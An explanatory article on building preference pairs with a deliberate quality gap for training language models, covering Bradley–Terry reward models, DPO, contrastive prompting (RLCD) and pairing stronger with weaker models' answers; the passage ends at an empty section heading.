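# Building preference pairs with a deliberate quality gap

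## What is a comparison pair, and why make one answer worse on purpose?

Preference learning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By the time it begins, a model can already predict text and reply to questions in the expected form. Preference learning then teaches it which replies are better, using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers. A judge, which can be a person or a model, marks one answer as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer).

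Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that for both people and models, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Grading answers on a scale is also harder than comparing them, since two annotators seldom mean the same thing by seven out of ten. But a comparison only ranks the two answers against each other, so the chosen one can contain mistakes as long as the rejected one is worse.

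### From pairs to a better model

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The classic method for improving the policy with preference pairs uses a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into this score.

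They then need a rule that connects scores with comparisons. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

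Training adjusts the reward model until the marks in the data look probable. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model's training loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. The correction to the model also shrinks, and is about ten times weaker for a pair the model already ranks correctly by 3 points than for a pair it scores as a tie.

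Developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

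Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any given reward, the best policy under the drift penalty has an exact formula. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

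loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without first learning a score or sampling new answers during training. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on existing preference data, but reports that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in direct comparisons.

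### Who judges, and whose answers

Human labels are slow and expensive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of them with a language model's judgments. Their model wrote two answers to each prompt in a large set designed to provoke harmful replies. A model then read both answers as a multiple-choice question and picked the one that better followed a written principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which has since become a default method.

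Lambert's rule of thumb is that labels from human judges have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI judges have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, which averages out as you collect more labels. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as favoring longer answers, and more labels don't reduce it.

The other choice is where the answers come from. An on-policy answer is sampled from the policy being trained. An off-policy answer comes from another model, an earlier version, or the same model under a different prompt. People who collect preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, for any answer from the current family of models. The distinction matters because the training signal covers the answers in the dataset, but the policy later generates its own answers.

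Researchers have not settled how much it matters whether the answers come from the model being trained. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), whose title states its conclusion, started from conflicting results, some suggesting that training on fresh samples was important and others that fixed datasets were sufficient. Practice also varies. As Lambert recounts, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, made sure that some answers came from the model they were training. A year later, the teams behind two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family.

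### When both answers are good

Suppose a landlord asks a strong model for a short note telling a tenant that the boiler repair has slipped from Tuesday to Thursday. The model writes two notes. Both give the new date, apologise, and offer two electric heaters, but one opens with the apology and the other with the date. After rereading them for two minutes, a judge picks the one that opens with the date, but might well pick the other a week later.

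In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories, each pairing GPT-5 with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On average, two readers agreed on the better story 51.9 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Haste does not explain the low agreement, since the readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. But on three pairs where the difference in quality was clear, all seven agreed.

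The study attributes the disagreement to taste. Each reader was fairly consistent about the qualities they cared about, but those qualities differed from reader to reader. If that is right, some pairs have no correct label. Seven readers from one university is a small sample, though, and fiction is probably an extreme case. The study's automatic judge, a group of language models, preferred the model with more reasoning training in 59 of the 60 pairs, while that model received 55.2 per cent of the human votes. The judge's scores partly followed sentence length, so a developer who trusted its labels because they were more decisive would have been misled.

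People also disagree about ordinary assistant replies. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different ratings 50.1 per cent of the time. Some of those ratings must have differed only in degree, such as "better" and "much better", so the figure overstates how often the experts picked opposite winners.

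AI feedback runs into the same trouble when both answers come from one prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help smearing someone and both sampled answers go along with it. The judge, the small model LLaMA-7B, gave one answer a 0.422 probability of being better and the other 0.577. About 60 per cent of the pairs produced a narrower margin, so this was a fairly firm verdict for that judge. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but the answers they compare have improved too.

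Close pairs are still useful. The Bradley–Terry model predicts split votes when two answers are nearly equal, so a split vote is evidence that they are. In *Whose Gold?*, crowdworkers and experts differed widely on single items, yet their averaged judgements ranked the six models identically. But close pairs need many more judgements. If a judge picks the better of two close answers 55 per cent of the time, a majority vote needs about 160 independent judgements to be right nine times in ten. If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, three judgements are almost enough.

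### Forcing a gap

Developers can instead arrange for the two answers to differ. The quality gap is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one, and a constructed pair is one whose answers somebody produced or selected so that a gap is likely. There are four main ways to do it:

- Prompt a model once for a good answer and once for a bad one, as RLCD does.
- Take the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weaker one.
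- Start from a good answer and damage it, for example by deleting a step or inserting an error.
- Sample many answers from one model and keep only the best and the worst, as in a method called West-of-N.

The last of these still needs a judge or a reward model to find the best and worst answers. The other three can do without one, because the label comes from how the answers were produced (a "label by construction"). In the boiler example, a developer could tell the model to be vague and get a note saying that someone may come by at some point this week. Anyone would reject that note, so the developer doesn't need to ask for a judgment. The method sometimes fails, because a model told to write badly may still write well.

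Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a reward model learns from such labels. Suppose one process generates the chosen answers and another generates the rejected ones, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. Then the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and the score that training aims at is, up to a constant,

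r(y) = log[ p₊(y) / p₋(y) ]

where p₊(y) is the probability that the good process produces answer y, and p₋(y) the probability that the bad process does. The score therefore measures how typical an answer is of the good process. That is the same as quality only to the extent that the two processes differ in quality and in nothing else. Pairs in which one answer is an edited copy of the other break the independence condition, and the Bradley–Terry model may then be the wrong one for the data.

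Yang and colleagues also described the tradeoff that all four methods make. The methods produce pairs with more accurate labels on average, but these pairs lie further from the classification boundary, the line between better and worse that the reward model has to draw. They acknowledged that a classifier normally benefits from examples near its boundary, but argued that nobody has labelled those examples reliably, so leaving them out may be better.

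The drawback of making one answer worse on purpose depends on how the reward model is used afterwards. Late in training, it has to compare frontier pairs, in which both answers are near the best that the policy can currently produce. A strong policy does not write vague notes about boilers, so the reward model has to judge finer differences, such as whether the apology or the date should come first. A dataset full of vague notes has no examples of that choice. Experiments are needed to show whether training on wide gaps also helps the reward model judge narrow ones, and three separate quantities are relevant.

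A deliberate gap is meant to raise label accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the answer marked as better really is better. Label accuracy depends on the pairs as much as on the judge. Bai and colleagues found that models could pick the better answer in well over 90 per cent of 221 comparisons from earlier work, so they wrote 217 harder ones to get a more useful test.

Information per label is how far one label moves the learner's estimate of what makes an answer better. The label on the vague note is certainly right, but a competent model learns almost nothing from it. If a judge's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a label would give the most information about the difference in scores when the two scores were equal. The statistical information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better answer wins, so it is 0.25 at a tie and under 0.05 once p reaches 95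 per cent. This is a reason to use close pairs, but it assumes that the judge's errors are purely random. If the judge settles near-ties by length, the learner gets information about length from those labels.

Comparison coverage is how well the pairs in a dataset span the comparisons that the reward model will later have to make. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this connectivity in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* and define it using two candidate scoring rules, f and g. Each rule implies a difference in score between the two answers in a pair. Connectivity is the average squared disagreement between the rules' differences over the training pairs, divided by the same average over the test pairs, for whichever f and g make that ratio smallest. A ratio near zero means that two rules can differ far less on the training pairs than on the test pairs. For example, "notes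 with a date win" and "notes with a date win, and among those the friendlier one" agree on every pair that sets a friendly dated note against an equally friendly vague one. Adding another thousand such pairs, all correctly labelled, would not distinguish the two rules.

Real datasets can have wide gaps without good coverage. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety, produced a wider average score gap than SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit (10.8 against 8.8), but covered the test comparisons less than a quarter as well. The model trained on HH-RLHF put 74.0 per cent of the test pairs in the right order, against 78.4 per cent for the one trained on SHP. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs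 gave the best result, 82.2 per cent, with the widest gap of the four and the second-highest coverage.

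## How do contrasting prompts produce a labelled pair?

Prompting is a cheap way to force a gap, because the model that writes the good answer can also write the bad one. Yang and colleagues called their version reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD). It has five steps:

1. Take a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply.
2. Make two copies and describe the coming reply differently in each. The positive prompt might announce a "harmless response" and the negative prompt a "harmful response".
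3. Sample one reply to each copy from the same model.
4. Mark the reply to the positive prompt as chosen, without asking anyone to compare the two.
5. Train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

The paper gives two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to produce the quality the developer wants, and the wording of the two must otherwise match as closely as possible. Matching matters because the reward model learns every difference the prompts create between the replies. If a developer asked for a helpful reply in three polite sentences and an unhelpful one in five blunt words, politeness and length would both affect the score.

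Yang and colleagues suggest that matching the prompts' wording often deserves more effort than strengthening the contrast, because RLCD amplifies small hints. When their harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness, the policy soon learned the shortcut of opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They then removed many of those mentions.

The harmlessness example is the conversation about smearing someone, where both ordinary answers went along with the user. Under the positive prompt, the model called the claim a bad idea and probably false, and warned that it could damage the other person's life. Under the negative prompt, it told the user to go ahead even though nothing justified the claim. Neither reply is especially well written, but almost anyone would label the pair the same way.

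For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. They widened the gap further by attaching the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a positive prompt presented the previous replies as harmful and the next one as harmless.

### The 2023 experiments

In every experiment, the team trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that is very weak by current standards. The three tasks were replying harmlessly in offensive conversations, giving helpful answers, and outlining a story from a premise. Each task had about 40,000 prompts. LLaMA-7B generated the pairs in one version of the experiments, and LLaMA-30B generated them in another.

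The main baseline was RLAIF, with the same model writing and judging the answers. For each comparison between methods, human annotators rated 200 pairs of final outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs. The two methods' human scores add up to nine, so 4.5 is a tie.

RLCD clearly beat RLAIF with data from the 7B model. Human annotators scored it 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness, 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness and 5.97 to 3.03 on outlines, and GPT-4 preferred it in 79 to 85 per cent of comparisons. Most of this advantage disappeared with data from the 30B model. RLCD's human scores fell to between 4.51 and 4.76, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on helpfulness (52.2 per cent) and outlines (64.1 per cent).

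The contrast between prompts seems to have produced RLCD's win over RLAIF at 7B. When the team used the positive prompt for both of RLAIF's answers, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD 81.2 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 89.9 per cent on helpfulness. Turning RLAIF's graded labels into yes-or-no labels like RLCD's didn't close the gap either. The value of the rejected answers is less certain. Human annotators rated RLCD and a model fine-tuned only on the positive answers about equally on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49), though they preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27).

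Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often it agreed with the labels. They also tested each method's reward models on 2,000 pairs labelled by people.

| Task and model writing the pairs | Label accuracy, RLAIF | Label accuracy, RLCD | Reward model on human labels, RLAIF | Reward model on human labels, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
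| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 45.7% | 55.9% |

RLCD's labels were more accurate than RLAIF's in every row, but far from perfect. On harmlessness at 7B they were barely better than chance, so either the prompts often failed to control the model or the separate reward model was a poor check. RLAIF's harmlessness labels were worse than chance. One of the paper's explanations is that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may favour the harmful one because the word "harmful" appears in the question.

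The helpfulness results at 30B are the most relevant to stronger models. RLCD's labels were 8 points more accurate, yet its reward model was only half a point better on pairs that people had labelled. The two gains were measured differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the worry that the benefit of correct labels on constructed pairs transfers only partly to ordinary pairs.

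Length also complicates the results. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained on RLCD's 7B data wrote 118 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one), against 35 for RLAIF. When the prompt asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF policy's answer was only that he was an American inventor and businessman, while the RLCD policy wrote a long paragraph about the light bulb and other inventions. The longer answer is clearly more helpful here, but a judge that favors longer answers would also have preferred it. With 30B data, the averages were much closer, at 108 and 85 tokens. The longer outputs didn't always win, since GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines at 30B even though they averaged 89 tokens to RLCD's 139.

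### Should the prompt or a judge supply the label?

RLCD differs from RLAIF in both how it generates answers and how it labels them. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but had the model that wrote them relabel them, as in RLAIF. They then trained a policy on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare the results.

At 7B, the labels assigned by construction won 86 to 14 on harmlessness, 86.3 to 13.7 on helpfulness and 88.8 to 11.2 on outlines. At 30B, they won only 54.6 to 45.4 on harmlessness, and they lost on helpfulness (47.3 to 52.7) and outlines (36.4 to 63.6).

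A label by construction is most useful when a model can write a bad answer on request but can't reliably recognise one. LLaMA-7B was in that position. LLaMA-30B was already near the point where a judge's labels are as good or better, and judges have become far more capable since. A developer with a strong judge can still use a negative prompt to create the gap, but has little reason to trust the prompt over the judge about which answer is better. Labelling by prompt still takes less compute, particularly for long answers, because a judge doesn't have to process both of them.

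GPT-4 was the only evaluator in this test, and the paper warns that it may have disagreed with people more often at the 30B level. The paper still draws a similar lesson, that developers could make harder training examples by pushing the two answers closer together if they had a judge that is accurate near the boundary.

### Why a prompt can be right about close pairs

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simple model to show that labels assigned by construction can beat a judge's labels on narrow quality gaps as well as wide ones, although one would expect them to fail on the narrow ones.

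Suppose quality is a single number, and a model's answers to one prompt vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1. The judge estimates each answer's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the answer with the higher estimate.

In ordinary AI labelling, both answers come from the same prompt. The judge picks the wrong answer only if its errors favour the worse one and outweigh the true difference. The errors favour the worse answer half the time, and because they have the same spread as the true differences, they are also larger half the time. The judge is therefore wrong on a quarter of pairs, which gives an accuracy of 75 per cent. On close pairs, where the true difference is at most 0.2, the errors are nearly always larger than the difference, and accuracy falls to 52.8 per cent.

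Now let the positive prompt raise the average quality to 3 points above that of the negative prompt. The difference D between the two answers follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 2. The label is right whenever D is above zero, which happens about 98 per cent of the time. For a close pair, the question is whether D is more likely to be slightly above zero or slightly below it. The ratio of the two densities answers that:

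density at +d / density at −d = exp(−(d − 3)² / 4) / exp(−(d + 3)² / 4) = e^(3d)

When the true difference has size d, the label is therefore right with probability e^(3d) / (1 + e^(3d)), or σ(3d). At d = 0.1, the middle of the close range, this gives 57.4 per cent, which matches the paper's simulation. Close pairs sit in the lower tail of a distribution centred on 3, where the curve is still rising, so slightly more of them fall on the correct side of zero than on the wrong one. For a prompt gap of g the formula becomes σ(gd), so a wider gap makes the labels on close pairs more accurate.

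The prompt gap also makes close pairs rare. Under these assumptions, about 112 of every 1,000 ordinary pairs are close, and the judge labels roughly 59 of them correctly and 53 wrongly. With a prompt gap of 3, only 12 in 1,000 are close, and the judge labels about 7 correctly and 5 wrongly. The second set is labelled more accurately, but a model can learn very little from it about close comparisons.

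A gap of 3 is also much wider than any gap in the real data. In this model, the 68 per cent label accuracy on helpfulness at 7B would correspond to a gap of about 0.7, which would put accuracy on close pairs under 52 per cent. The real gap was probably somewhat wider, because the reward model used to check the labels was itself sometimes wrong. The real judge was also less accurate than the assumed one, at 56 per cent instead of 75.

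By the same arithmetic, a judge whose error fell from 1 to about 0.38 would match the 57.4 per cent on close pairs and be right on nearly 89 per cent of ordinary pairs. With any less error, the judge is better even on close pairs, and it labels many more of them. The paper recommends weaker contrasts in the prompts for larger models, whose answers and judgements should both vary less, so that the pairs don't all become trivial. The arithmetic treats quality as a single dimension, so it leaves out any change of style that the prompts cause.

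### Contrasting prompts without a separate reward model

Later methods kept the contrasting prompts but usually trained the policy directly with DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, also found a way to check the labels without asking the model for a verdict. They took each finished answer and computed how probable the model found it under each of the two prompts, p₊ and p₋. Their score for a pair is

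R = log[ π(a₁ | p₊) / π(a₁ | p₋) ] − log[ π(a₂ | p₊) / π(a₂ | p₋) ]

where a₁ is the answer to the positive prompt and a₂ the answer to the negative one. Each half is the log ratio that a reward model would have to learn from RLCD's pairs, computed directly from the model that wrote them. Their version of DPO then pushes the two answers further apart when R is large.

The sign of R agreed with human labels 79.4 per cent of the time on answers that Llama2-7B had written under the contrasting prompts. The model's written judgments of the same pairs agreed only 56.8 per cent of the time. R evidently captured information about quality that small models' written judgments missed. But on answers from an existing dataset, R agreed with human labels only 51.0 per cent of the time. This suggests that R mostly detects which prompt an answer came from, which tracks quality only when the prompts created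 the difference. It would be risky to use such a score to rank a strong policy's ordinary answers.

In GPT-4's comparisons on a safety dataset, the resulting 7B policy beat RLCD's policy 43 per cent of the time, lost 25 per cent and tied the rest. Removing the contrasting prompts hurt performance more than removing the score. Against the full method, the policy trained without contrasting prompts won 24 per cent of comparisons and lost 53 per cent, while the one trained without the score won 17 per cent and lost 30 per cent.

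Another weakness is that the rejected answers may be ones the policy would almost never write, in which case training to lower their probability does little. *Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about RLCD and its relatives, and the West-of-N paper also criticises RLCD's data as off-policy. Xiang and colleagues had a language model write a good and a bad principle for each query, then trained a data generator to behave differently under the two. Given the bad principle, the generator learned to favour the policy's ordinary, unprompted answer over the good answer. Its rejected answers were therefore worse than the chosen ones but still close to what the policy would write.

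On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model compares answers with reference answers, plain contrastive prompting raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model from 20.6 to 29.5 per cent, and the trained generator raised it further to 35.0 per cent. For a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already aligned, the corresponding figures were 20.1, 23.8 and 25.6 per cent, so both gains were smaller.

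The same study trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. Adding 60,000 plain contrastive pairs to a strong dataset of 80,000 lowered the average score from 84.5 to 83.5, while adding pairs from the trained generator raised it to 86.3, mainly through gains in reasoning and general chat. On the hard chat comparisons, where the worse answer is easier to mistake for the better one, adding either kind of constructed pair lowered the score from 78.6 to about 75. Adding the same number of pairs from UltraFeedback lowered it further, to 72.7, so the contrasting prompts can't be the only cause of the drop.

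*PopAlign* (2024) also includes prompts that instruct the model to think about what makes a response good, or how to make one unhelpful or harmful, before writing it. Its DPO stage uses the original instructions without these additions, so the policy learns to produce the better kind of response without being told to.

Some recent projects use a special prompt only for the chosen answer. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model writes the chosen answers with a list of character traits in its prompt, and the developers leave the list out of the training data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen answers for safety training. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the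 conversation, avoided both problems. The rejected answer was the model's normal response.

This arrangement reduces the quality gap but keeps the rejected answers on-policy. It is also consistent with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that a larger contrast helps mainly by improving them.

### Contrasting hints on the policy's own answers

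Researchers have since applied the idea to grading answers rather than writing them. When developers train a model on mathematics, they often have it attempt each problem several times and use a program to check the final answers. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. To find the steps that mattered, researchers show the model a correct solution as a hint and measure how the hint changes the probability of each token in its earlier attempt.

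Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, found that the hint mostly changed the model's style. With a solution in view, the model favoured shorter and more confident phrasing. The average shift was 0.263 on style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but only 0.083 on numbers and mathematical symbols. Their remedy was to repeat the measurement with a wrong solution and subtract:

signal for a token = log π(token | correct hint) − log π(token | wrong hint)

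The wrong solution comes from one of the policy's own failed attempts. Both hints use the same template, and even the wrong one carries the label "Correct final answer". This is a stricter version of RLCD's rule about matching surface form. Any effect the two hints share should cancel, so that more of the difference is due to correctness.

A single wrong hint was unreliable because wrong solutions tend to vary more than correct ones. If the hint contains one mistake and the attempt another, the hint does not necessarily make the attempt's tokens more likely, so the signal can have either sign. When Pan and colleagues used the least similar wrong solution as the hint, the average signal for failed attempts had the wrong sign 51 per cent of the time. Averaging the probabilities over several randomly drawn wrong solutions brought this below 8 per cent. The 51 per cent figure is a worst case,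 so it overstates how often a single random hint would give the wrong sign.

The training results still favour several hints. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, was 66.9 per cent with one wrong hint, 68.9 with two and 69.7 with four. Across three mathematics tests, the full method scored slightly higher than GRPO with this model (79.1 against 78.6 per cent), and the gap was larger on logic puzzles (69.3 against 66.0).

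A negative prompt in RLCD may have a similar limitation. A model told to be "unhelpful" produces the kinds of bad answer it associates with that word, which may not include the mistakes it makes when trying to help.

One wrong hint can be enough. Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, used only the final answer from one failed attempt, and their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6 per cent across five visual mathematics benchmarks, against 57.4 for GRPO. As in RLCSD, the checking program decided whether to reward or penalise an attempt, and the contrast only adjusted how strongly each token counted. When Pan and colleagues removed that safeguard, their 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 78.4 to 75.7 per cent on mathematics. The score fell slightly more, to 74.8, when they kept the safeguard but left out the wrong hints.

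In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained on the contrast alone, using the known outcomes only to choose the hints. When they only pushed the model away from a wrong solution, its responses grew until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed. Pulling it only towards a correct solution made responses shorter without improving test results. When they did both, accuracy rose steadily and response length stayed under control.

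## What can be learned from pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's?

A weaker model makes mistakes even when asked for a helpful answer, and these can include mistakes that a negative prompt may not produce. To build a pair, the developer sends the same prompt to a stronger and a weaker model and marks the stronger model's answer as chosen.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used an early form of this idea to train an assistant called ALMoST. They relied on a rule of thumb: bigger models answer better than smaller ones, and any model answers better when its prompt contains more and better example conversations. They set up five versions of LLaMA and ranked them in advance:

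1. 30 billion parameters, with three examples that the team wrote to encourage fuller and more faithful answers
2. 30 billion parameters, with five examples from a published set of helpful, harmless and honest conversations
3. 13 billion parameters, with three examples from that set
4. 7 billion parameters, with three examples from that set
5. 7 billion parameters, with one example from that set

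All five answered the same 10,000 queries, and an answer from higher up the list counted as better than one from lower down. This rule failed often enough to make the reward model's training unstable, so the team added two filters. One removed answers with signs of failure, such as "I don't know". It also dropped a pair if the chosen answer was both shorter than the rejected one and unusually short for that query, because very short answers were often failed generations. The team did not require the chosen answer to be longer, because the reward model would then have learned to reward length.

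For the other filter, Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 20,000 pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and kept only the pairs for which its scores matched the ranking. Five ranked answers can form ten pairs, so the queries could have supplied 100,000 comparisons, but the final dataset had 13,000. ALMoST's labels therefore came from how the pairs were constructed, and the reward model could remove a pair but not change its label.

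The resulting reward model picked the better answer in 76.0 per cent of 221 test comparisons, slightly more than a 7B model trained on ChatGPT conversations (74.7 per cent). But the assistant was also trained to imitate the best-scoring answers from the stronger 30B model. ALMoST therefore doesn't show whether such pairs help when neither answer is better than what the policy can already write.

### Learning from two weak answers

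In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that some preference pairs can improve a policy even though the chosen answer is no better than the policy's own. They argue that training the policy to imitate that answer (supervised fine-tuning) does no good, but training it to prefer that answer to a worse one takes the policy beyond the chosen answer's level. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap between the two answers.

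Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when imitating the chosen answers makes it worse. The first evidence came from UltraFeedback, after all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better were removed. Imitating the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

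To isolate the effect of the quality gap, Geng and colleagues ran a toy experiment that defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 headings. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the initial average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each answer left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

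The contrast clearly produced the effect. But the policy learned from the pairs which way to change and not when to stop, and 81 headings is too many. This matters less for general quality, since an answer can't be too correct, but it does matter for any other difference between the two answers.

Geng and colleagues then tried ordinary answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model in the same family, so the chosen answers were on average exactly as good as what the model already produced. Its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when they swapped the labels instead, and to 62.7 when they trained the model only to imitate its own answers. These differences are small, but all are in the expected direction.

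### Matching a much more expensive dataset

The main experiment used Tülu 3. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Qwen 2.5 72B and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Tülu 3 before preference learning. They replaced the answers with ones from two small models of the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Generating the new answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation.

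| Preference data | Average of the model writing the chosen answers | Policy's average on 11 benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | much stronger models | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

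The best cheap dataset matched the expensive one, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). About a third of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, but most of the other benchmarks improved too.

The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Qwen 3B scored 64.0 on it, below the policy's 71.3, yet training the policy to prefer Qwen 3B's answers raised its score to 78.6. The mathematics results are less clear because Qwen 3B, though no stronger than the policy on average, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the policy's 31.2. Some of the policy's improvement there may be ordinary learning from a better model.

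Model size was a decent substitute for a judge in labelling the better answer. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5 per cent of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, so by GPT-4o's standard about one label in five was wrong. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead didn't help, as the policy averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with labels from model size. The difference is probably because GPT-4o's labels made the policy's answers about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 penalises length.

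The recipe also worked on a second starting model. OLMo 2 7B rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and to 54.8 with the judged dataset that its own developers built.

### Which models to pair

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which can form 21 pairings. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it, and measured the gap between the paired models by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers per model from 1 to 5. The trained model's results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, which may explain why a much cheaper dataset could match it, since both had gaps beyond the point where a wider one helps.

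The answers' absolute quality mattered less. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the policy, a better one added little, and training the policy to prefer 3B answers helped more than training it to imitate 72B answers. This is in tension with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which ranked the quality of the chosen answers as most important. Geng and colleagues did find a lower limit, though, since chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B, which is far weaker than the policy, gave a smaller gain than the quality gap predicted.

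Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, did harm. During training on them, the policy became less likely to produce the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. These pairings probably also had some of the narrowest quality gaps, so it isn't certain whether the narrow gap or the high quality of the rejected answers caused the damage. Either way, a developer who upgrades both models can end up with worse data.

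### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

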